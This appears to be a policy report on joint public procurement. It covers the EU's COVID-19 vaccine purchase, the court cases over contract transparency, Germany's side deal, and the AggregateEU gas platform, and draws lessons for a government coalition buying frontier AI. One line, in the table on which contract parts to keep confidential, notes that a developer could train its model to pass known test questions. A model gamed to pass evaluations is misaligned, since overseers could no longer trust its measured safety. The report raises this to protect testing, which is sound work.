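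Pfizer sued Poland and Romania in Brussels in autumn 2023. It sued the countries rather than the Commission because they had bought the doses. On 1 April 2026 the court ordered Poland to accept about 64 million doses and pay around €1.3 billion, and Romania to accept about 29 million and pay around €600 million. It held that neither the fall in infections nor the war in Ukraine justified cancelling or changing the contract, and that Poland had not proved that Pfizer abused its market position, according to Notes from Poland (2026). Some of the doses will probably be destroyed unused.

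By June, interest had raised Romania's debt to about €680 million and was adding €81,000 a day, as Dima (2026) reports in *România plătește 81.000 de euro pe zi către Pfizer*. Romania was preparing an appeal and asking Pfizer whether the country could take useful medicines instead of vaccines. Poland had appealed by early August and asked the court to suspend enforcement, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland appeals Brussels ruling in Pfizer vaccine dispute* (2026).

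Over the summer, without waiting for the appeals, Pfizer had Eurocontrol, the body that manages European air traffic, freeze the fees it collects for the Polish and Romanian air traffic agencies. These fees provide about 80% of the Polish agency's revenue. On 12 November a Brussels court lifted the Polish freeze after the agency argued that it had no part in the dispute, but the ruling did not cancel the €1.3 billion claim (Notes from Poland, 2026, *Belgian court overturns seizure of Polish air-traffic agency's funds*). On 20 November Romania's agency announced that Eurocontrol had resumed blocking its funds (Ilie, 2026, *Pfizer a poprit din nou conturile ROMATSA*).

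### How much of this was due to pooling?

Equal access is the gain most attributable to the joint purchase. Four of the larger and richer members had already made their own deal with AstraZeneca when the EU scheme began. If those four had kept buying on their own, the other 23 would have had to compete for later doses with one another, the UK and the United States. Instead, members as different in size as Malta and Germany could claim doses from the same contracts in proportion to their populations.

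Pooling also let small countries back eight vaccine candidates based on four technologies. Regulators had authorised five of the vaccines by the end of 2021, and extra Pfizer deliveries made up for the shortfalls at AstraZeneca and Janssen. A large country could spread its risk without a coalition, as the UK did with seven manufacturers, but this would have been much harder for a country of one or two million people. This fits Wang and Zahur's finding that joint buying of medicines helped small buyers most.

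The negotiators also kept the EU's product liability law in force under every contract, although manufacturers wanted the immunity from lawsuits that they had in the United States. However, governments agreed to cover much of the cost of any claims.

It's harder to say how far pooling caused the late deliveries. The Commission had to create a buying system from nothing, and the governments had to agree on it first. Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors' report on vaccine procurement discussed in European Parliament* reports that Monika Hohlmeier, a German member of the European Parliament, defended the Commission on similar grounds, noting that it had to act without formal authority. A coalition with a standing agreement could avoid some of that delay.

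Other weaknesses came from the way the EU ran the purchase. The Commission did not consider which skills its negotiators needed, while the British and American teams included supply chain experts. It set up a task force on production only in February 2021, eight months after the steering board was set up. The task force examined four manufacturers in detail, but in three cases it finished only days before the contract was signed, too late to influence the terms. Later contracts were better. Four gave the EU discounts for late delivery, and two signed in 2021 included penalties to protect the EU's priority from 2022. The negotiators had learned from the first contracts, but these terms may also have become easier to obtain as supply improved.

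The surplus can also be reasonably defended as insurance. In May 2021 nobody knew how long protection would last or whether new variants would require repeated vaccination, and running out again could have cost far more than €19.50 a dose. But governments could have insured themselves with a smaller firm order and a larger option to buy more, perhaps at a higher price per dose. The pooled system made over-ordering more likely, because it allocated doses by population rather than by expected demand and treated a government's silence as agreement. It also made mistakes harder to correct, since under the first Pfizer contract a country with too many doses needed the companies' consent even to give them away.

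## How much of a joint contract must the public be allowed to see?

When people asked to read its vaccine contracts, the European Commission blacked out passages including the rules on giving away surplus doses. In 2024 an EU court decided that the Commission had not justified hiding those rules and several other clauses, but prices stayed secret. The same access law would apply if the Commission bought frontier AI for member states.

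### What EU law requires

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to see documents that the EU institutions hold. Applicants don't have to give a reason. If an institution refuses, they can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again or misses the deadline, they can sue or complain to the European Ombudsman.

Under one of the regulation's exceptions, an institution must withhold material if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless a stronger public interest calls for disclosure. The *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (2026), written by an adviser to the EU's highest court, summarises the case law. The institution must explain how disclosure could "specifically and actually" harm the company, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical.

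The EU's data protection rules set a separate test for privacy. Someone who asks for officials' names must show that they need them for a specific purpose in the public interest. If publishing the names might harm the officials, the institution must weigh the officials' interests against that purpose.

Another exception covers public security and defence, and no competing public interest can override it. It played no part in the vaccine rulings but would matter for AI. If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution must release the rest.

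The regulation does not bind national ministries, which follow their own countries' laws. In a coalition that included Japan or the UK, applicants could send the same request to several governments and read whichever copy had the fewest redactions.

### Who asked for the vaccine contracts?

In January 2021 a group of Green members of the European Parliament asked for the contracts signed so far and any later ones. Their political group, Greens/EFA, names them as Margrete Auken, Tilly Metz, Jutta Paulus, Michèle Rivasi and Kim van Sparrentak, and says they wanted to know the price, among other things. In May two lawyers made a similar request on behalf of 86,000 petitioners, and also asked who had negotiated for the EU and whether the negotiators had any interests in the manufacturers.

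The Commission published redacted contracts that summer and less heavily redacted ones in February 2022, after both groups had gone to court. According to Rantos, the Commission told the petitioners in 2021 that the hidden passages concerned prices, delivery timetables, production capacity, subcontractors, scientific information and business strategy. The Commission also held 22 declarations from negotiators stating that they had no conflict of interest. It released one copy without a name, saying the others differed only in the name, signature and date.

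Some of this secrecy no longer protected much. The members of parliament pointed out that the prices and the full AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna contracts had leaked between December 2020 and April 2021.

### Which redactions did the court reject?

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, decided both cases on 17 July 2024. In the members' case, it had ordered the Commission to give it the complete contracts (General Court of the European Union, 2024), so the judges could check the redactions against the originals without making the text public.

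EU judges annulled the Commission's refusal to disclose the indemnification clauses in its vaccine contracts, under which member states would reimburse manufacturers for certain damages. *The Commission did not give the public sufficiently wide access* (2024), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives the main reasons. The public already knew that manufacturers had received this protection because they had taken on extra risk by developing vaccines quickly, and the Commission had not shown that disclosing the details would harm them.

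The General Court also rejected the redaction of two definitions, "wilful misconduct" in the AstraZeneca contract and "best reasonable efforts" in two Pfizer contracts. The second definition matters because without it, a reader can't tell how much the supplier has promised. When AstraZeneca delivered late, a Brussels court had to work out what the same words in its contract obliged the company to do.

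The court also ruled against withholding the rules on donating and reselling doses, because, as with the definitions, the Commission had not explained what harm disclosure would do. In the petitioners' case, it ruled against hiding the negotiators' identities as well. It found that people could check for conflicts of interest only if they knew the negotiators' names and jobs, and that the Commission had not properly weighed the need for such checks against privacy.

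The court dismissed the rest of both claims, so the remaining redactions stood. This fits the case law Rantos cites, which treats information on commercial strategy, sales and business relations as potentially sensitive. The Commission was still withholding prices in July 2026.

### The Commission's appeal

The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. On 11 June 2026 Rantos advised the judges to reject the Commission's arguments on indemnification and on the negotiators' names. At the court's request, he did not examine the disputes over the two definitions and the donation rules.

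The Commission had argued that people who knew the exact limits of a manufacturer's protection might bring unjustified lawsuits in the hope of a payout. Rantos answered that a patient's right to sue does not depend on who reimburses the manufacturer afterwards. He also found the warning of mass litigation unsubstantiated. The Commission had noted that more than 70% of Europeans had received at least one dose, but the large number of people who could sue is not evidence that publishing the clause would lead them to do so.

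The Commission also feared that competitors would exploit gaps in a manufacturer's cover, for example in advertisements. The General Court had replied that all the manufacturers had obtained broadly similar clauses for the same legitimate reason, so disclosure would not foreseeably give one an advantage over another. Rantos found no legal error in this. He also rejected the Commission's complaint that the General Court had addressed possible damage to the companies' reputations too briefly.

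On the negotiators' names, the Commission argued that a private person who checks officials' impartiality may just be curious, and that disciplinary bodies and prosecutors can do this instead. It also said the negotiators had a technical role because a steering board made the decisions. Rantos replied that the data protection rules let any person apply, that officials must be impartial at every stage, and that nobody outside can verify an anonymous declaration.

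The Commission's most serious objection was that supporters of conspiracy theories might harass or attack the negotiators. The General Court had accepted that unwanted contact was a real prospect. Rantos did not weigh the danger again because he considered this part of the appeal inadmissible, since it identified no legal error and repeated points the General Court had already considered. The case therefore doesn't establish that negotiators' names must always be public. An AI coalition might have a stronger case for withholding a negotiator's name if it had evidence that a foreign intelligence service was targeting that person.

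Opinions like this one do not bind the court, though Pala (2026) notes that they often influence its judgments. The judges were beginning their deliberations when the Court of Justice of the European Union issued its press release on the opinion, *Advocate General Rantos* (2026). No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. The judgment will supersede the opinion and could restore some of the redactions.

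### What happened to the Pfizer text messages?

The New York Times and one of its journalists brought a separate case over text messages between Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Pfizer's chief executive. The Commission had refused their request for the messages, saying it did not hold them.

In January 2022 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found maladministration in the Commission's handling of an earlier request from another journalist, because the Commission had never explicitly asked von der Leyen's office to look for text messages. It had asked only for documents that met its own criteria for registration, and it did not think text messages met them.

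Courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says it does not have a document. But in its *Judgment of the General Court* (14 May 2025), the General Court of the European Union ruled against the Commission because it had not plausibly explained why the messages did not exist or were not in its possession. The judgment also dealt with document retention and the principle of good administration.

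*Commission appeal in COVID vaccine contract case should be dismissed*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the General Court ruled that the Commission had to disclose the messages. That overstates the ruling, since the court faulted the Commission's explanation and could not order it to publish messages it might not have. The European Commission's *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court*, by contrast, interprets the ruling narrowly. It acknowledges that the Commission should have explained itself in more detail, but stresses that the court did not question its policy on registering documents.

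The Commission did not appeal. Von der Leyen says she no longer has the messages, so the newspaper did not get them even though it won the case. In July 2025 she survived a European Parliament censure motion that accused the Commission of a lack of transparency about the messages.

### Can secrecy get the buyers a better deal?

A supplier might offer a discount only if its other customers won't find out. Suppose an AI developer offers six governments 20% off contracts worth €120 million a year. The discount costs it €24 million. If the terms become public and customers who pay €2 billion demand the same discount, it could lose another €400 million. The developer would then refuse a public discount but might agree to a secret one.

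Publishing one deal could also weaken the coalition in the next. A developer that knows the most the governments have paid, or which testing demand they dropped at the last minute, has a better idea of how far it can push them. The coalition should therefore keep its negotiating mandate and fallback plans private while talks continue. EU law exempts documents about decisions an institution has not yet taken from disclosure, if releasing them would seriously undermine its decision-making.

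In the appeals, the Commission argued instead that disclosure would harm the manufacturers through lawsuits, competitors and bad publicity, so Rantos did not have to decide whether disclosure weakens a public buyer's bargaining position. His reasoning suggests that such a claim would need specifics, such as which future negotiation would suffer and what the supplier would learn.

Price secrecy has drawbacks for buyers too. Governments that can't see what others pay find it hard to recognise a bad offer, and the price may become public anyway, as it did when Pfizer's court claim against Romania revealed the price per dose.

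The case for secrecy is weaker for safety terms. A developer that gives the coalition a right to pre-deployment testing may worry that other governments will ask for the same. But if the coalition's purpose is to make AI safer, it should welcome those requests.

### Which parts of an AI contract should be public?

The vaccine rulings turned on the harm that each redacted passage could cause if published. An AI coalition could sort its clauses the same way:

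| Part of the contract | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to test models, report incidents and give notice before ending the service | Public | Outsiders can check whether the developer does what it promised |
| Definitions, penalties and indemnification | Public | They determine what the duties are worth |
| Negotiators' names, jobs and declarations of interests | Public, unless there is a specific threat | Outsiders can look for conflicts that an official missed |
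| Unit prices, discounts, computing capacity and release plans | Auditors and parliamentary committees | Competitors and other customers could exploit them |
| Test questions and detailed methods | Evaluators and security-cleared overseers | A developer could train its model to pass, and attackers could copy harmful techniques |
| Protection of model weights (the trained parameters), and weaknesses awaiting repair | Evaluators and security-cleared overseers | An attacker could use them immediately |

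Test results are hard to classify. The closest legal precedent concerns the European Medicines Agency, which withheld some technical data on the Pfizer vaccine that the manufacturer BioNTech had submitted. Bollen (2026) explains in *EU General Court* that the General Court examined the unredacted documents and accepted that the numerical test results reflected the company's know-how. Competitors could have used them to save research time and money. Submitting the data to a regulator had not made them public. An appeal is pending.

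The applicant in that case had also failed to show a stronger public interest in disclosure, partly because the agency had already released its conclusions and most of the relevant information. A coalition that wants to protect its test methods would therefore benefit from publishing its findings, which could include which model its evaluators tested and when, what dangerous abilities they found, and whether the developer fixed the problems before release. The precedent is only a partial guide, because whether an AI model will help with a cyberattack is less like a trade secret than a measurement of a vaccine's active substance is.

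Governments should also stop withholding information on security grounds once the reason for secrecy has passed. Under the access regulation, exceptions last only as long as the content needs protection. Governments could disclose a weakness in a model a fixed time after the developer repairs it, but might keep a test method secret for as long as evaluators use it.

The contract should also specify who may read the withheld parts. Even the five members of parliament had to sue for the full vaccine contracts. The coalition could name a committee in each parliament and give its auditors access to everything, including the security sections. Otherwise, officials could label an embarrassing clause a security matter and nobody outside would know.

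Auditors also need records to inspect, and the EU's auditors lacked them for von der Leyen's talks with Pfizer. Officials negotiating with an AI developer could agree at the start to keep their messages with the developer, including texts, and to transfer them to an official archive before changing phones.

A coalition would do best to settle the public version of the contract before it signs. In *Transparency victory*, a statement from Transparency International EU, Hinds (2024) regrets that the Commission had not put in place measures for publishing information on its own initiative. The members of parliament requested the vaccine contracts in January 2021, and nearly six years later the highest court had still not ruled on the disputed clauses.

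## What keeps members from making their own deals?

On 8 September 2020, less than three months after EU governments agreed to buy COVID-19 vaccines together, Germany signed its own preliminary deal with BioNTech for up to 30 million extra doses. All the governments had promised not to make separate deals, but Germany faced no penalty. A coalition buying AI would face the same temptation, and its supplier could probably offer side deals more cheaply than BioNTech could.

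### Germany's side deal

The EU was already talking to Pfizer and BioNTech in July 2020. Ten days after signing with Germany, BioNTech (2020) wrote to the Commission in support of its joint bid with Pfizer for the EU contract. *Corona-Impfstoffversorgung als öffentliches Gut*, an answer by the German federal government (Bundesregierung) to questions in parliament, dates the main terms of the EU deal to 15 October and the contract to 20 November. Germany's deal therefore came more than ten weeks before the EU's.

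Germany had signed a similar memorandum with CureVac for up to 20 million doses on 31 August. It then held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. On 10 September, two days after the BioNTech memorandum, Germany and the Commission asked all members to add national money to the EU vaccine fund so that the EU could sign quickly with BioNTech and Moderna, according to the German government's *COVID-19-Impfstoffbeschaffung von Bund und EU* (2021).

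The public learned of the deal in January 2021, when critics accused the German government of ordering too little vaccine and officials defended themselves by pointing to the extra doses. On 6 January a Commission spokesman said he had no information about a German deal and supposed that the 30 million doses were part of the EU's order, EUobserver reported. The German health ministry replied that the EU had known about the memorandum, according to *European Commission denies Germany breaking ranks on COVID-19 vaccines buying strategy* (Banks, 2021). On 8 January Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that no member state could negotiate in parallel, but her spokesman would not say whether Germany had broken the rules.

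The German government justified the deal by pointing to its research grants. It had awarded BioNTech €375 million and CureVac €252 million, and expected both companies to make an appropriate share of their production available in Germany. It approved BioNTech's grant the day after signing the memorandum. Officials said Germany would receive its extra doses only after the companies supplied the EU's orders, including 300 million further doses that the Commission announced in January. These details come from Business Recorder's *Germany secured 50mn vaccine doses from CureVac, BioNTech* (2021), a reprinted Reuters report.

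Some headlines, such as The Week's *Germany ‘violates’ EU joint vaccine scheme by buying 30 million extra doses*, overstated what Germany had done. The memorandum was a declaration of intent, and at the end of January Germany was still negotiating a binding order. It is unclear whether Germany ever placed one.

Members of parliament asked the German government why it hadn't bought the BioNTech and Moderna doses that the EU had reportedly turned down. The government answered in *Förderung von Forschung und Entwicklung eines Impfstoffes gegen SARS-CoV-2* that the EU agreement ruled out separate purchase deals with the same manufacturer.

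### What did the agreement forbid?

In Article 7 of the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on approving the agreement with Member States* (2020), governments promised not to start their "own procedures for advance purchase" of a vaccine if the Commission was dealing with its manufacturer for them. If a joint contract obliged countries to buy, a country that opted out could negotiate its own deal with the manufacturer, but only after the Commission had signed.

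The wording left gaps. It covered "advance purchase", so a government could argue that it was free to buy a vaccine after regulators approved it. It also referred to procedures for buying, so Germany could argue that a memorandum linked to a research grant was not covered. But the article's heading, "Obligation not to negotiate separately", points to a broader ban.

The Deutscher Bundestag's researchers took the broader view in a short legal analysis, *Zur unionsrechtlichen Bewertung der Beschaffung von Impfstoffen durch Mitgliedstaaten* (2021), which concluded that Germany's deal probably conflicted with Article 7. The analysis gave little weight to the fact that Germany had dealt with BioNTech alone and the EU with BioNTech and Pfizer together, because Germany and the EU were buying the same vaccine.

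### Why did no sanction follow?

The agreement set no penalty, so the Commission would have had to rely on general EU law. Kyriakides (2021), the EU's health commissioner, called Article 7 a binding commitment in a letter to health ministers on 12 January. She asked for copies of any bilateral deals. She also reminded ministers of their treaty duty of "sincere cooperation", which forbids members to undermine the EU's common aims, but she did not threaten any government with consequences.

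A case against Germany might have failed. The Bundestag's researchers doubted that Article 7 was legally binding. The regulation behind the scheme let the Commission buy for member states but contained no provision stopping them from buying for themselves, and health policy is mainly a national responsibility. The researchers also thought EU law left little room for a separate contract between the EU and its members.

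The duty of sincere cooperation was a firmer basis, but whether Germany had breached it depended on the deal's effects. The Commission would have needed to show, for example, that the deal led BioNTech to deliver less to the EU, deliver later or demand a higher price. The researchers had no evidence on these effects and reached no final conclusion. If Germany really was last in line for delivery, the deal may have done little harm.

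The Commission never explained its restraint, but politics probably also mattered. During the EU talks, Germany had guaranteed to take up to 100 million BioNTech doses, and its health minister, Spahn (2021), told members of parliament that the EU contract would probably not have come about in that form without this promise. Punishing the scheme's largest member during a shortage could have done more damage than the memorandum.

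### Why was Hungary's case different?

Hungary bought vaccines from Russia and China in early 2021, and its foreign minister said the EU scheme had been too slow. The Commission raised no objection under Article 7. According to Macau Business' *Hungary orders two million doses of Russian vaccine*, a Commission spokesman said members could not negotiate with companies that had or were discussing an EU contract, but could sign with developers outside the EU's strategy. Hungary's purchases were not side deals, because they took no doses from the other members' suppliers and gave those suppliers no way to divide the coalition.

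Euronews (2021) reports that Hungary agreed to pay the Chinese company Sinopharm €30 plus VAT per dose for five million vaccine doses. That was about twice the €15.50 that the EU reportedly paid Pfizer, according to Daily News Hungary. A small country that needed vaccines immediately had little bargaining power on its own.

For AI, the equivalent would be a member that buys a Chinese or European model while the coalition negotiates with OpenAI. This could help the coalition, since a member with a working alternative can more credibly threaten to walk away from OpenAI.

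### When does a side deal pay?

Suppose governments A and B want a developer to accept pre-deployment testing, which would cost it €20 million a year. The developer makes €15 million a year in profit from each government's contract, so it agrees to testing if both governments would otherwise leave, but refuses if only one would.

The test is worth €10 million a year to each government. The developer offers A a €12 million discount to drop the demand. If A accepts, B loses the test and has also wasted €2 million on the negotiation. B could still give up the service, but this would no longer achieve anything, so it settles for the standard terms. If both governments rush to make side deals, the developer has no need to be generous and gives each a discount of only €3 million. The table shows what each government gains or loses compared with the standard terms, in millions of euros:

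| | B holds out | B makes a side deal |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds out** | A 10, B 10 | A −2, B 12 |
| **A makes a side deal** | A 12, B −2 | A 3, B 3 |

A does better with a side deal whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both make side deals, they end up with €3 million each instead of €10 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the developer wins over A alone, it pays €12 million to avoid a €20 million test and saves €8 million. But this works only if B gives in. If B stopped buying anyway, the developer would lose B's €15 million as well as the €12 million, for a total of €27 million, which is more than the test costs. One member that is certain to stop buying in that case can therefore protect the others.

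Members are less tempted to make side deals when they expect to buy together again. If A takes a side deal and B never cooperates with it again, A gains €2 million this year but loses €7 million in each later round, when it gets €3 million instead of €10 million. The side deal is not worth taking if, after each round, the chance of another is above 22%. If the supplier offered A €20 million, that chance would have to exceed 59%. A minister who expects to lose the next election may also care little about later rounds.

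A penalty above €2 million makes holding out the better choice for A if it expects B to hold out too, but the penalty must exceed €5 million if A expects B to make a side deal. If the coalition would discover only half of all side deals, these penalties would have to be twice as large.

The German case was milder than the one in the table, because BioNTech still signed with the EU. The other members worried about deliveries instead. Kyriakides warned that a bilateral contract for the same vaccine would probably have an overlapping delivery schedule, so one member's extra doses could delay everyone else's. Spahn thought that Germany and France could probably have bought vaccines by themselves, but asked what use this would be if the pandemic continued in neighbouring countries that Germany's economy depended on.

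### Can a coalition prevent side deals?

An exclusivity clause is the obvious protection, though Article 7 shows how one can fail. A stronger clause would cover memoranda, grants and informal talks, set a penalty, and let a named court or arbitrator impose it. But a stricter clause also hurts members more when joint talks drag on, so governments would be more likely to accept one that expired after, say, six months without a contract. The coalition could also ask the supplier to promise not to approach members separately, though the supplier has little reason to agree before it has signed anything.

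A most-favoured-customer clause requires the supplier to offer the coalition any better terms it gives someone else. In the example, the developer would have to extend A's €12 million discount to B, for a total of €24 million, which would cost it more than accepting the test. PAHO's vaccine fund has such a clause for prices. But the clause takes effect only once a contract is signed, so it can't protect the first negotiation, when the coalition is most fragile. It also works poorly for favours that are hard to price or copy. If a developer builds a data centre in one member country, it is unclear what it owes the other five.

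Members can also each pay a deposit that they lose if they leave the coalition. A deposit of €6 million would work like the penalty above. The EU's vaccine fund did not have this effect, because most of the money came from the EU budget and Germany kept its full share of the joint doses despite the memorandum. The fund also paid the manufacturers directly. Buyers can less credibly threaten to walk away from a deal when the supplier may keep their advance, so an AI coalition should hold the deposits itself.

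Publication makes side deals harder to hide. Germany's side deal stayed out of the news for four months. However, a published deal can also show other members what they could get by leaving, and governments may publish late. Hungary presented the release of its contracts as a push for openness, but Direkt36 notes that the government published the Sinopharm contract six weeks after signing it, having first refused several media requests. A confidential register, open to all members before anyone signs, would give the coalition time to respond. Kyriakides's request for copies was a step in this direction, but it came after the signing.

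The coalition might instead allow extra purchases once the supplier has filled the joint order. Kyriakides asked members that wanted more doses to tell the Commission and the other governments first, so that the Commission could negotiate for everyone interested. Germany received more than its population share of some vaccines within the scheme. It was allocated 50 million of the 160 million doses in the first Moderna contract, or 31%, although it has about 19% of the EU's population, presumably because other members had not taken their full shares.

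A rule that the joint order must be filled before members' separate orders is hard to enforce when outsiders can't see whose order a factory is filling. It also becomes less attractive to members each time the coalition orders more, because their own purchases are delayed further. The rule doesn't suit AI subscriptions either, since they have no point at which the order is complete. A coalition could instead let members buy additional services once the joint contract starts, as long as the same safety terms cover those services.

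### Why could an AI supplier split a coalition cheaply?

BioNTech had a limited number of doses, so anything it promised Germany had to come from new production or another customer's share. An AI developer can often offer a government something valuable while giving up little. Letting one more ministry try a new model early takes some computing time and staff attention. A developer that already plans to build a data centre in Europe can put it in the country whose government is wavering. Neither offer is a purchase, so a clause like Article 7 would not clearly cover it. Developers also already sign national agreements with single governments, so such an approach looks like ordinary business.

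Discounts can also be cheap for the developer. In the earlier example, six governments each paid €20 million a year, of which €5 million was profit, and the test cost the developer €20 million. If the test is worth €4 million to each government, its total value of €24 million exceeds its cost. But the developer needs to win over only three governments, because the other three can then threaten it with a loss of €15 million, which is less than the test would cost. Giving three governments a discount of slightly more than 20%, or €4 million each, would cost the developer a little over €12 million, and it would avoid the test as long as the others then settled.

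Recruiting more members than the threat requires makes it more expensive for the developer to break the coalition. With ten governments, the developer would have to win over seven, at a cost of more than €28 million. But the first to leave may accept much less than €4 million each, because they expect the others to secure the test without them and the model to be safer for everyone. The coalition can't withhold a safer model from them, but it can reserve the detailed test results and early warnings for the members that stayed.

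## What did joint buying of gas and ammunition achieve?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU tried to repeat its joint vaccine purchase with natural gas, and a year later with artillery shells. Companies requested tens of billions of cubic metres of gas through a common platform, but only a small part is known to have led to contracts. For shells, governments agreed on the money and quantity, but European factories could not make enough in time. Eight months after the deadline, the EU was still slightly short of the million shells it had promised Ukraine.

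### How AggregateEU worked

In 2021 Russia supplied 45% of the EU's imported gas. The loss of most of that supply pushed the wholesale price from €51 per megawatt-hour in August 2021 to a peak of €339 a year later, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Security of the supply of gas in the EU* (2024). The European Commission wanted to stop EU countries from outbidding one another for replacement gas.

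The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2576* (2022) provided the legal basis for joint gas buying. National governments adopted it in December 2022 under Article 122 of the EU's main treaty, which allows emergency measures on energy supply without consulting the European Parliament. The Commission launched the buying platform, AggregateEU, in April 2023. Its buyers were companies such as gas retailers and manufacturers rather than governments.

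Each company told the platform how much gas it wanted and where. PRISMA, the firm that ran the platform, added up the requests for each delivery point and invited suppliers to make offers. It then ranked the offers by price and shared them out in proportion to the requests. If one company had asked for 80 units and another for 20, and the cheapest supplier offered 50, PRISMA would match the first company with 40 of those units and the second with 10.

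The Commission's role ended there. Buyers and sellers then negotiated privately, and the prices they had seen on the platform did not bind them. *EU Joint Purchasing of Gas* (2023), an Oxford Institute for Energy Studies paper, stresses that the platform matched only volumes and left the final price and all other terms to these talks. Companies could appoint a central buyer or sign a contract together, but could also buy alone or not at all.

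Governments had one firm duty, which was to ensure that their companies requested gas equal to 15% of the country's gas storage target. This applied to the 24 member states connected to the EU gas grid and came to about 13.5 billion cubic metres (bcm) for the whole EU, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council agrees on substance of new measures on joint purchases of gas*. The duty did not require companies to buy the gas. Member states also excluded Russian gas from the scheme.

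Companies requested far more than the minimum. The table shows the results in bcm:

| Round | Requested | Offered | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, April–May 2023 | 11.6 | 18.7 | 10.9 |
| Second, June–July 2023 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 12 |
| Third and fourth, September–December 2023 | about 26.5 | about 27 | about 19 |
| Fifth, March 2024 | about 1 | about 2 | about 1 |
| First "mid-term" round, February 2024 | 34 | 97.4 | about 34 |
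| Second "mid-term" round, March 2025 | 29 | almost 31 | almost 20 |

The figures for the first two rounds come from a factsheet by the European Commission (2023). The Commission had originally announced offers of only 13.4 bcm for the first round. The figures for the third, fourth and fifth rounds are differences between running totals in the Commission's *AggregateEU one year* (2024) and *AggregateEU*. Companies in the mid-term rounds could look for contracts of up to five years, so 34 bcm in those rounds does not mean 34 bcm a year. The matched figure for the first mid-term round is an estimate from a later total.

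### Why matched gas was not purchased gas

A match meant that a supplier had offered gas at a place where a company wanted it. The company could still reject the price, and the supplier could still sell to someone else. Three people with knowledge of confidential data told the Financial Times (*EU joint gas-buying effort fails to ignite market*) that companies had contracted and reported only about 1 bcm, a little over 2%, of the 43 bcm matched in the short-term rounds.

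EU officials told the newspaper that companies did not have to report their contracts, so the true share could be higher. But two energy companies, including Norway's Equinor, said that taking part had led to no deals. A diplomat said governments had struggled to persuade companies to sign up and fill the quotas. Some of the requests therefore probably came from companies that had little intention of buying and were helping their government meet its quota.

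The auditors read the figures more favourably. Companies requested 54 bcm in 2023, four times the compulsory amount, which the auditors took as a sign of "genuine interest". That may be right, but the requests were non-binding, so companies risked almost nothing by making them. A company that found no acceptable offer could also request the gas again in the next round, so the totals may count some demand twice. Suppliers' offers were also non-binding, which helps explain how they could offer almost three times the requested amount in February 2024.

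Officials still cite the matched volumes as evidence of success. In April 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the platform had helped to pool 90 billion cubic metres (bcm) of demand and match 77 bcm, according to the European Commission's *EU Energy and Raw Materials Platform*. She gave no figure for the amount of gas that companies had bought.

A matching platform for AI would have the same weakness. If the six governments in the earlier example only registered their €120 million of demand for tested AI together and then negotiated separately, the developer would again weigh the €20 million cost of a test against losing €5 million in profit from one customer, and would refuse each of them.

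### Did the platform lower prices?

To tell whether the platform lowered gas prices, someone would need to compare what companies paid under contracts that began there with what they would have paid elsewhere for the same gas at the same time. The Commission had no right to see the contracts. The auditors note that it could not tell whether companies had bought jointly or separately, or whether they had paid less than on the main trading exchanges. Companies planning to buy more than about half a billion cubic metres a year had to notify the Commission in advance, but a notice of an intended purchase does not show the final price.

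Comparing prices before and after the launch doesn't show what the platform achieved either. Gas averaged about €45 per megawatt-hour in 2023, far below the 2022 peak, but the EU had also used 18% less gas between August 2022 and March 2023. The Commission attributed a sixth of the winter's fall in demand to warm weather, and high prices had led some factories to stop production. The auditors, citing ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, point out that price gaps between European markets had already narrowed substantially by the time AggregateEU opened. They could not identify a market failure that the platform corrected, or what it added to existing trading platforms.

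It also isn't clear that the scheme brought more gas to Europe. In Energy Connects' *EU Lines Up Joint Gas Deals for Tenth of Its Storage Needs*, the analyst Tom Marzec-Manser noted that most of the first round's results were for pipeline gas, and only a little over 20% were for liquefied gas, which ships can bring from new suppliers. He took this as a sign that the round had attracted little new supply. If the same sellers would have sent the same gas anyway, the platform gave buyers another way to reach sellers but no extra bargaining power.

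Small companies had the most reason to use the platform. Two thirds of the companies looking for gas were small by the Commission's definition, and the industry association Eurogas told the Financial Times that access for small buyers was the platform's "sole advantage". The Commission also argued that the platform made the market more transparent and used Europe's collective buying power to get more competitive prices. The claim about transparency is plausible, since the platform published information on demand and supply, but nobody can check the claim about prices without the contracts.

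Joint buying would improve access to sellers less for AI than for gas. A small gas retailer in a landlocked country may not know who would sell it a shipload of liquefied gas, but any ministry can contact OpenAI. The difficulty is getting the developer to change its standard terms. A shared list of the terms other governments had obtained would help with that more than a list of sellers.

A coalition could avoid the auditors' problem by recording each member's price and terms before joint talks began and giving auditors access to every later contract. Changes in safety terms would be easier to detect than savings on price, because auditors could check whether each member had a right to testing before and after the talks. They would still have to check whether the developer had started offering that right to everyone.

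### What became of the gas platform?

PRISMA ran AggregateEU until 31 March 2025. In July 2025 the Commission opened a successor, the EU Energy and Raw Materials Platform, which also covers products such as hydrogen and critical minerals. A permanent law, Regulation 2024/1789, now requires the Commission to set up a mechanism for joint gas purchases, but companies take part voluntarily. In October 2025 the energy commissioner announced a relaunch of joint gas buying ahead of a planned ban on Russian gas, according to Enerdata's *European Commission restarts joint gas procurement scheme*.

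During another price shock in 2026, with gas prices up 140% since the end of February, von der Leyen told the European Parliament on 6 October that the EU should centralise the contracting rather than only connect buyers and sellers, as WAM's *Von der Leyen proposes centralising EU joint energy purchases amid rising prices* (2026) reports. CursDeGuvernare's *Nou mecanism pregătit de comisia europeană pentru ieftinirea energiei*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says a market operator would make the joint purchases. It also notes that large buyers had preferred their own bilateral deals to AggregateEU.

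Later that month, EU leaders noted that the Commission intended to bundle energy demand "on a voluntary basis", according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders push for deeper reforms to tackle energy costs*. A single operator could stop a joint request from splitting into dozens of private negotiations. But if large companies can stay out, the operator will mostly represent small ones, and suppliers won't know how much they would lose by refusing its terms.

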